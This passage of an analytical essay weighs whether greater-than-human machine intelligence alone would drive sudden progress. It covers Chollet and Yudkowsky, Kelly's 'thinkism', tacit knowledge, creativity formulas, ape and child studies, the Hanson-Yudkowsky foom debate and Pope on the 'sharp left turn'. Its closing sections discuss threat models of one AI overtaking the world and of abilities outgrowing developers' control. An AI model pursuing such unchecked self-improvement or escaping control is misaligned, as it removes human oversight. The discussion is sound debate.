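He also asks whether machines could simply read what humans have already written down. He accepts that this would give them a great deal, but says they would have to keep adding to it as the world changed, and that some know-how may require a suitable body. Because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, this case now looks more relevant, and more likely, than a powerful machine with no human culture in it.

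Levy thinks machines could in principle have a culture of their own. They might improve how culture accumulates by changing which innovations they copy or by testing variations in simulations. He calls the resulting rapid growth a "cultural ratchet" and grants that it could give machines greater intellectual powers than people have now.

He is optimistic because groups think better when their members have different opinions and assumptions. Machines would therefore have a reason to value human diversity and to keep people in good enough conditions to keep investigating questions that interest the machines. Humans could avoid falling too far behind by adopting the machines' innovations.

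This is the weakest part of Levy's paper. Machines that need different points of view could try to get them by building or training other machines differently, instead of relying on humans. Levy replies that using existing diversity may be more efficient than simulating it. That might be true at first, but it would depend on the costs, and people need food, land and decades of education. Even if machines did want human opinions, they might want only a few. Levy acknowledges that machines might simulate diversity well enough or outpace humans culturally, and that none of his arguments is decisive. His claim that great intelligence might not bring power by itself is stronger.

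### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He holds that what people achieve depends much more on their environment and civilisation than on their brains. Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published, quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

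Chollet first argues that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes those in worlds without any patterns, and our world has patterns. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule adapts to the bias of any such coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. A person who can also notice alternating heads and tails is more general still. This answers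 the objection based on the theorem. Chollet is still right that even a general learner needs experience of each new problem, but Yudkowsky can reply that it might need three days of experience rather than three decades.

Chollet also argues that brains need culture to develop, since children who grow up without human company reportedly can't acquire language later, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compares this with vision, which doesn't develop properly without light. Babies could be expected to have both light and company as humans evolved, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. The children's failure to acquire language therefore doesn't show how much of human intelligence is stored in other people. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the cultural theorists' better evidence, because the explorers in Levy's examples had grown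 up normally and still lacked the knowledge they needed.

Chollet also argues that if intelligence mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would run the world and solve problems that everyone else found impossible, which they don't. Yudkowsky responds partly by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of counterexamples: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" His better answer is that all humans have brains of nearly the same design and size, so we can infer little from the differences between them about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket doesn't show that humans can't.

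Chollet's observation holds for differences in IQ between people, but Yudkowsky has shown that it doesn't imply a limit on machines. A much larger or faster mind might still gain less than Yudkowsky expects.

Chollet argues that no individual could build an AI from scratch, because doing so takes countless people with their books, computers and mathematics. In his view, a superhuman AI would be one more contributor to this effort and could not design its own successor alone either. Yudkowsky replies with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything that generations of human players had learned. So a single system can sometimes get further than civilisation has, and he challenges Chollet to say why designing AI should be different from playing Go.

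Go may differ from other fields because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. A program can't test a new drug this way. Designing AI is in between, since researchers can run many of their experiments on computers, but the larger ones take time and a lot of hardware. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to Chollet's general rule, but it doesn't show how far a single system could get in fields where answers require real-world testing.

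Chollet goes so far as to say that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers, but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He finds it absurd to suppose they would progress no faster than before, and he is surely right. But he guesses they might go only 50 times faster, because they would often have to wait for their computers. Although the figures are invented, they illustrate Chollet's more moderate point that when one part of a system speeds up, the other parts start to hold it back.

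Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether progress speeds up. Chollet says that science has advanced at a linear rate even though it constantly produces better scientific tools, and that self-improving systems in general run into bottlenecks. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that no complex system grows exponentially, but it doesn't settle the question about science, because an economy can also grow by adding workers and machines. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a linear rate. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified machine to avoid the problem, but he gives little evidence for either claim.

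The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some people have had great influence. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, and he concludes that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger than the real one and ran faster. This conclusion fits the cultural theory better than Chollet's does.

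Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of how the number of learners affects skill. With β at 1 and α at 7, going from 1,000 learners to a million raises the gain in each round of learning from about 0.5 to about 7.4. If each round also takes a hundredth of the time, skill grows another hundred times faster. But a million copies of one program might make the same mistakes, in which case they would add much less than a million different people. The rounds can also speed up only if learners can quickly tell whose technique is best, and testing a fishing net, for example, requires fishing with it.

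## The view that imagination, practical skill and experiment are the main drivers

People who hold the third position think that most of science and engineering requires real-world tests, just as fishing nets do. They think progress also depends on new ideas and manual skill.

### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, introduced the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was criticizing a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI has molecular machines within days.

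Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days at least, and often months or years, of what he calls "calendar time", because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

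An AI might try to avoid the wait by simulating the cell. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, replies that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that researchers then have to check it against the real thing in real time. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. But engineers seldom need that much detail. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly's earlier writing, points out that designing a massive bridge is now routine calculation. Kelly's point is stronger in biology, where researchers often don't know which details they can ignore until they have done the experiments.

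He accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, partly by asking questions no human would ask, and he says he could be wrong about the rest. So he disagrees with his opponents less than the word "thinkism" suggests. His argument counts against a cure for ageing in the first week, but he gives no figure for the first decade, and a tenfold speedup in science would be consistent with everything he says.

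In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly also claims that the most imaginative researchers often succeed where the smartest fail, and that sometimes the winners are those who keep repeating an experiment until it works. He gives no figures, and studies of IQ and creativity are a better test of the claim than his impressions. The essayist and investor Paul Graham similarly observes in *Beyond Smart* (2021) that universities and research laboratories contain many very clever people who don't achieve much. He thinks Einstein's intelligence was necessary for his discoveries but not enough, and that new ideas also take an obsessive interest in the subject, an independent mind and even skill at writing, since people discover some ideas while writing. He doubts that "creativity" is a good name for what these clever people lack, because the term is vague and hard to separate from intelligence. If Graham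 is right that intelligence is necessary, their failures don't show that more of it would be useless, because they may have lacked something else.

Some critics argue that science is seldom held back by a lack of thinking. A century ago, physics recruited mainly well-off European and American men. It now recruits from most of the world and employs far more people, yet these critics say that fundamental physics has slowed down and that its recent progress has come from large, expensive experiments. They add that companies that depend on research spend most of their hiring budgets on laboratory staff, trials and sales, and little on people who build better tools for analysis.

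Neither observation shows much about superhuman minds. Physics may have become harder as physicists solved the easier problems, in which case it might not have progressed at all without the additional researchers. Having more researchers is also different from having better ones. And we can't infer from a company's budget what it would pay for a mind far better than any human's, because no such mind has ever been available.

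### Why instructions don't make a skilled worker

Kelly's argument is about missing data. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi identified a different obstacle, tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for any given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At half the speed, the curve must be four times as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and it wouldn't keep a beginner upright, because a beginner can't measure the angle and speed and calculate the curve in time. The rule also leaves out gravel, wind and the feel of the handlebars.

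A longer manual could cover gravel and wind, but Polanyi's argument applies to any manual. Knowing when and how to apply a rule is part of the skill that the rule describes. If the manual explains how to apply the rule, the reader has to know how to apply the explanation, and so on, until the reader has to do the right thing without instructions. Polanyi thought apprentices learn to do this by watching and imitating a master, and that they also pick up tricks the master doesn't know he uses.

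On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. He claims that nobody, even inside the company, knows how Zeiss makes them, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. He infers this partly from the fact that China hasn't stolen the method. This is suggestive, but special equipment and suppliers could also make the mirrors hard to copy.

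If Polanyi is right, an AI that had read every book would still lack much of what skilled workers know. But it might learn some of this by practice, as people learn to cycle without a full set of instructions. Smith suggests that firms could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and let AI find the patterns. He also gives the good precedent of language models, which learned to write fluently from examples. Researchers had tried for decades to find the principles behind human language and made little progress, and the models learned without anyone having found them. Polanyi's argument therefore seems to be a stronger objection to the idea that machines can learn skills from manuals than to the idea that they can learn them at all.

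### Creativity as variation and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought consists of producing ideas without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. He called this "blind variation and selective retention". Blind variation can be systematic rather than random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is still blind in Campbell's sense if they have no idea which key will fit. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he confused blindness with randomness in his earlier work.

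Simonton, who has done most to develop the theory, gives it a formula. Each idea gets three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *g* is the chance that the idea comes to mind straight away (Simonton calls this *p*).
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much its author already knew about its usefulness.

The idea's creativity is then

*c* = (1 − *g*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

An idea that is unlikely to come to mind at once (*g* = 0.1), works well (*u* = 0.9) and began as an educated guess (*v* = 0.5) has a creativity of (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.41. If its creator had been certain that it would work, *v* would be 1 and its creativity would be zero.

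On this definition, nobody, however intelligent, can have a creative idea while fully foreseeing its success. But this follows from the definition itself, and critics make a similar complaint about Campbell's original theory. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories, acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology, since anyone who goes beyond what they know is, to that extent, going blind. It answers that the theory may still be true and can be stated so that evidence could refute it. The values of *v* between 0 and 1 matter most for the dispute over intelligence, because a clever person may guess much better than others without being certain of any guess.

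*The Principle of Blind Variation* notes that people with a practical problem normally base their guesses on expectations from earlier trial and error, rather than trying things at random. Anyone who can learn from other people's failures can therefore make better guesses without repeating those failures, as the theory of cumulative culture would also predict.

A simple calculation shows how good guesses and persistence combine. Suppose each attempt at an invention has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

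1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Doubling either *p* or *n* raises it to about 86 per cent. Intelligence raises *p* by helping people choose promising attempts, while persistence and cheap trials raise *n*. When *p* is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *n*, so someone whose attempts are each a tenth as likely to succeed can keep up by making ten times as many. This is how Kelly's persistent researcher could beat a cleverer one.

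The slower and more expensive trials are, the more it is worth choosing them well, which is the opposite of what Kelly's argument might suggest. If each attempt takes a week and the researcher makes one at a time, 1,000 attempts take about 19 years. A researcher whose *p* is 0.01 has the same 63 per cent chance after 100 attempts, which take less than two years. Kelly is still right that there is a minimum time. If one attempt takes ten years, even a researcher whose first guess is always correct has to wait ten years to find out.

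### Deutsch on explanations

In the formula, persistence achieves nothing if *p* is zero. It is zero for people who have not yet thought of the right kind of solution, such as would-be aviators who only ever try flapping wings. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people find the right kind of solution through creativity.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch treats creativity as the ability to form new explanations of how something works and why. The tilt of the Earth's axis, for instance, explains why it is summer in Australia when it is winter in Europe. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can't derive such explanations from data, but have to guess them and then use criticism and experiment to eliminate the bad guesses. This is close to Campbell's theory, but Deutsch adds that a system either has the ability to explain or lacks it, and that one that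 has it can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Humans have it, so a machine could think faster or remember more than they do, but it couldn't have ideas that humans could never understand.

Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. He thinks that human minds are highly specialised, that machine minds will be specialised in other ways, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning.

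Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could matter a great deal. Given enough time and storage, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, but it would finish tomorrow's weather forecast too late to be useful. Similarly, people might be able to understand every explanation a machine produced and still be unable to produce explanations nearly as fast.

### What a better thinker could save

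Kelly's critics agree that science needs experiments, but their main reply is that a better thinker would need fewer of them and learn more from each. *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones to begin with. It cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once. If each compound had a 0.001 chance of working, independently of the others, one batch would have about a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one that worked.

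The choice of experiments matters most to the argument about intelligence. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. It doesn't show how, but a puzzle about bottles illustrates the idea with almost the same numbers. Suppose exactly one of a thousand bottles is contaminated. A technician who tests them one by one may need 999 tests. Another technician can find the bad bottle in at most ten tests by mixing a drop from each of 500 bottles, testing the mixture to learn which half contains it, and then halving the remaining bottles in the same way.

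No amount of intelligence could guarantee an answer in nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities, while ten can distinguish 1,024. A technician could do better only by already knowing something about the bottles, such as which factory had a leak. Good design removes about 99 per cent of the work here, and the remaining tests supply the minimum new information that Kelly says thought can't replace. Many real problems can't be halved so neatly. Drugs, for example, may interfere with one another when mixed.

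The technician who has heard about the leak is using old data, and the critics think people could get much more from the data they already have. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. It argues that the right genius could have built one much earlier. The balloon is a good example of an invention that didn't need new facts. It is less clear that it needed more intelligence, because Rome had plenty of clever people. Kelly could say that they lacked imagination, and Henrich that too few people were tinkering with hot air and cloth.

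A reader who discussed *Think Twice* online added that a machine could combine far more existing data than people can, without new experiments. AlphaFold did something like this for proteins, and both sides can cite it as evidence. It found patterns that no biologist had been able to use, but it relied on structures that laboratories had spent about half a century measuring.

*Think Twice* also questions whether treating ageing requires as much knowledge as Kelly assumes, since doctors might be able to repair the damage without understanding everything that causes it. That would shorten the research, but researchers would still have to test the repairs on living people. Confirming that a treatment adds decades to life takes decades, unless they find early signs that reliably predict longer life.

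### What evidence would decide

Historians could provide some of the evidence by estimating, for a large sample of discoveries, how long people took to make each one after the necessary facts and tools became available. Long delays, as with the balloon, would suggest that ideas were scarce. If most discoveries came soon after a new instrument or measurement, experiment was probably the limit. In Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024), Chapman suggests investigating what the best scientists actually do, which could show how much of their advantage comes from reasoning and how much from skill at the bench or a good choice of problem.

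AI makes more direct tests possible. Smith reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. This is consistent with Kelly's view, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow. A harder test would give several laboratories the same equipment and the same biology problem, with people choosing the experiments in some and machines of differing ability choosing them in others, and count the experiments and months each laboratory needed. If better machines needed far fewer, limits on thinking had been a large part of what slowed the work. Researchers could separately test whether old data can be enough for a new discovery by training a machine only on what physicists had written by 1904 and seeing whether it arrived at special relativity, which Einstein published the following year.

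## What separated humans from other apes, and whether it predicts a sudden jump in AI

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Humans have since built cities, while chimpanzees still use stones to crack nuts. If humans advanced further because they reason better, a machine that reasons better than humans might surpass them in the same way. But if humans advanced because they began to learn from one another and keep what they learned, the case for a sudden jump in AI is weaker, since engineers already train machines on human knowledge. Psychologists have tried to test these two explanations by giving children and apes the same problems.

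### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of what separates humans from other apes. If humans have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, and use these to acquire their other skills, young children should be far ahead of apes in dealing with people but about level with them in dealing with objects.

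They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Everyone took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else do it. These are some of the success rates:

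| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to work out where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, and that the results gave no support to the general intelligence explanation.

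The averages fit that conclusion, but they depend heavily on two short tests. The social score is the average of three parts, and one part is just the problem that participants solved after watching someone, which they tried only three times. Without that part, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Similarly, children and chimpanzees tie on cause and effect only because of the stick task, which each of them tried once. On the other three cause-and-effect tasks, the children averaged about 80 per cent and the chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern too, and suggest that humans may be unusual in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be closer to better reasoning than to a purely social skill.

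The ages also complicate the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The researchers chose toddlers because older children have been to school, and they attribute much of what children gain later to culture. But children's brains also mature, and a test at one age can't separate the effects of culture from those of brain maturation. The toddlers had also already been exposed to culture, since they had been talking for about a year.

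Later researchers gave versions of the same tests to other animals. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* report that monkeys and ravens do about as well as apes. If the tests barely distinguish a chimpanzee from a raven, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two reason equally well. Social skill doesn't guarantee technology either. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs outperform chimpanzees on social tasks, but dogs have no technology.

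### A puzzle box with three stages

Five years later, Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to produce cumulative culture on a small scale. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which gave a better reward than the last. Sliding a door released carrot, pressing a button let the door slide further and released apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released a grape. Children got increasingly attractive stickers instead. Because each stage built on the one before, members of a group could get further by sharing what they had found.

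Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had 30 hours each with the box. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four others reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and only two got as far as the second stage. Thirty-five children aged three and four, in eight small groups, had only two and a half hours, but 15 of them reached the third stage.

The children also helped one another. The researchers counted 23 occasions when one child told another what to do, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin teach another or voluntarily give it food. Children who received more instruction or more gifts tended to get further, and all 15 who reached the third stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues looked for other reasons why the animals might have failed, but found no sign that theft discouraged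 the successful animals or that dominant chimpanzees kept the box to themselves. They also trained one female in each of four other groups to solve all three stages in front of the rest, but this helped very little. They concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and a willingness to help others.

They hadn't checked whether a child could solve the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave it to another 35 children, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes, and nine reached the third stage. The children in groups had still done better on average, mainly because more of them got started. Of the 35 children in groups, 27 solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those who worked alone. But the difference at the third stage, 15 children against nine, could easily be due to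 chance. Reindl and colleagues suggest that being in a group may have made the children keener to try the box without teaching them much about it.

The children's success is hard to attribute entirely to social learning, because about a quarter of them solved the box alone in 20 minutes. Only one chimpanzee in 33 solved it in 30 hours, even with others to learn from, so individual ability probably explains a good part of the gap. But that ability may come partly from culture, because English four-year-olds have already seen plenty of doors, buttons and dials. An adult had also told the children that the box contained stickers and encouraged them to try for more.

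Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, questioned in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* whether the children would have shared so readily if their reward had been candy. She also thought it too early to conclude that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture, since they can imitate and help each other.

More recent evidence supports her caution. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to discover themselves. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that wild chimpanzees have gradually improved their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey. He infers this from differences between populations,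 since nobody has watched the improvements build up. If he is right, the difference between humans and chimpanzees is one of degree, though very large.

Teaching and imitation may also matter less than the puzzle box experiment suggested. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to build baskets that could carry as much rice as possible. Some could examine earlier participants' baskets but could not watch the makers or ask them anything. Over successive builders, their baskets improved as much as those of people who could imitate or be taught, although teaching produced sturdier baskets. But the participants had grown up around baskets, so the experiment shows only that people who already have a culture can sometimes add to it without a teacher.

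### Copying steps that do nothing

Humans also copy steps that are visibly useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children aged three to four how to get a reward out of a box, using both useful and useless steps. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were easy to spot, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children still copied them, as *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts. When apes can't see how a box works, they copy the useless steps about as often as children do, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*.

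Adults also copy unnecessary steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, set up a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher pose as a visitor and open it with some unnecessary steps. Most of the adults and children who watched then copied every unnecessary step, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

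This habit of copying everything can preserve techniques that nobody understands. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots and then let them stand for two days, which removes the cyanide. Few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, so a cook might think some of the steps were pointless, and skipping them could poison the family.

Over-imitation doesn't show that children reason worse than chimpanzees. Children may understand that a step is useless and copy it anyway because they think it is part of the game, just as people clink glasses before drinking without believing that it affects the drink.

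### Explorers without local knowledge

Explorers offer a different comparison, because they had the same kind of brain as the people whose land they entered. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took 128 men and two well-equipped ships to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all of them died. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a magazine article about Henrich's work, Holmes (2016) recounts that the Inuit lived comfortably in the same area and that their name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat". They knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses, and heat them with seal oil. Henrich argues that nobody could work all of this out in one lifetime, and that Franklin's men died because they hadn't learned it from anyone.

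The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters in the same bay from 1903 with a crew of six. The Inuit taught him to dress in skins and drive dogs, and he later completed the passage. He was probably no more intelligent than Franklin's best officers, but he was willing to learn from people who knew how to live there.

Robert Burke and William Wills had a similar problem in Australia. In 1861 they returned from crossing the continent to find that most of their party had just left the camp at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then gathered and pounded nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker despite eating a lot of it, and both died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that limited the harm. The explorers had apparently learned which plant to eat but not how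 to prepare it. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

These cases show that healthy, intelligent adults can die in places where people with local knowledge live well, but not how much of Franklin's disaster was due to ignorance. His 129 newcomers would have struggled to find enough food on King William Island however well they hunted, while Amundsen had to feed only seven people. Scurvy and general starvation may also have contributed to the deaths of Burke and Wills.

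The explorers also had only months or years to learn what local people had worked out over many generations. Their failure shows that human intelligence doesn't produce good techniques quickly, but not how long a much better mind would need. Somebody had to think of each technique, or at least notice that an accident had helped, and we don't know how clever those people were. A modern chemist could probably discover what was wrong with the nardoo, but would use methods and equipment that many other people had developed.

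Amundsen's success may be more relevant to AI than Franklin's failure. He learned in two winters what the Inuit had taken far longer to develop. A machine that could learn from people equally well wouldn't have to rediscover what they know, although it might still have to practise the skills they can't fully explain.

### Neanderthals and the long delay

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and Henrich suspects they lost out to modern humans because they lived in small, scattered groups. This would support the cultural theory if their brains worked as well as ours. But skulls show little about how a brain was organised, and Neanderthals may have needed more brain tissue to control their heavier bodies. They may also have died out for other reasons, such as disease or a changing climate.

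The timing of human progress is better evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Modern brains alone can't explain this delay, just as they can't explain the late arrival of science. Humans rose suddenly by the standards of evolution, but their rise took thousands of generations.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who pulls ahead

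In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought that humans had pulled ahead of other apes because they could share what they learned, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to a change in the human brain. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

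Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the best ones secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart's team invented the mouse and developed early forms of hypertext and video conferencing, hoping these tools would help people build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team with an AI would be an exception.

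Yudkowsky replied that human brains took over and Engelbart didn't because of differences in cumulative advantage, where each success makes the next more likely, and in how quickly a system's output becomes something it can use to improve itself. Engelbart's tools made his colleagues somewhat more productive but didn't give them better brains, so his failure is only weak evidence about a machine that redesigns its own mind. Yet Hanson's point about small insights would still apply if designing a better mind also took thousands of them.

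Hanson also argued that leaks of information reduce the gap between competitors. He thought this was why farming and industry had produced less one-sided results than the origin of life, in which our form of life seems to have eliminated all others. But leaks help only those who can use them. Chimpanzees could watch humans make fires for thousands of years without learning how. Rival AI companies can hire each other's researchers and study each other's products, so it should be harder for one company to leave the others behind than it was for humans to leave chimpanzees behind. This is weaker evidence about whether humanity as a whole could keep up with AI.

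### Whether a cultural jump can happen twice

In an online discussion (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Ngo said he had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AI would take off because humans had. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because the human takeoff seemed partly due to a sharp cultural shift that wouldn't occur when people trained AI.

Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages humans lacked. Nobody can join several human brains together or make one much larger, but engineers can run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was hard at the time to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power while it ran. That objection is much weaker now that developers train models to reason at length before they answer.

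Yudkowsky also replied more generally that complicated systems often have thresholds. Even if humans crossed one by acquiring culture, he thought people shouldn't treat it as a unique event and should expect some strange thresholds in the history of AI too. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that progress will be smooth, but we can't infer from it where a threshold lies or whether AI will reach it soon.

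Ngo thought that people would smooth out many of these thresholds by doing whatever AI couldn't yet do. An AI that designs experiments well but can't carry them out is already useful if a technician can run them. When robots can also do the technician's job, the added gain is smaller than it would be if the designs had been useless until then. Our ancestors had nobody to fill such gaps. Ngo suggested that if another intelligent species had already had a culture, humans could have learned from it and developed more gradually.

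Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen at first and expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human workers altogether. A jump could still come at the end, because a company whose machines do 99 per cent of a job has to wait for a person to do the rest, and may speed up a great deal when it no longer needs that person.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AI could do before it had general intelligence. Ngo expected it to become better at research than people at the 10th percentile of intelligence, who have whatever general ability chimpanzees lack. Yudkowsky guessed that it would stay below their level. AI has since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve. Either Ngo was right, or those systems already have much of the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind. In both cases, AI reached this point through a series of increasingly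 capable models that people could test.

### Pope on the learning that evolution threw away

Some writers predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its developers can control, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives the most detailed explanation of why the human takeoff might not recur in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that humans took off because evolution had been wasting nearly everything that animals learned.

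An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it has learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection then makes a small change to the genes of the next generation, which has to start learning again. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could start from a better position.

Pope illustrates the size of this change with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, the next generation receives the equivalent of about 120,000 updates, while evolution makes a single update to the genes. Culture would then accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This figure treats an update to a brain as equivalent to an update to a species' genes, and nobody knows how to compare the two accurately.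 Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, which would make culture's advantage even larger.

He sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones, letting each learn for a long time, and then deleting them all to make a slight change to the design. They often train new models from scratch, but each generation uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier generations together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering everything that went into them would help only a little.

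Pope cites OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is good evidence that some measures of ability improve smoothly, but weaker evidence about the abilities that matter most for a takeoff. Smooth improvement in predicting text might still bring sudden improvement in other abilities, such as running a research project.

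Pope's account of animals is also incomplete. Many animals pass on information by means other than genes. Young animals watch their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have brain cells that respond both when they do something and when they see another monkey do it, which seems useful for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and many animals could do it, it is odd that only humans made such rapid progress. By Pope's own figures, a species that passed on just one ten-millionth of its learning would keep about 120 updates' worth per generation, compared with one from evolution.

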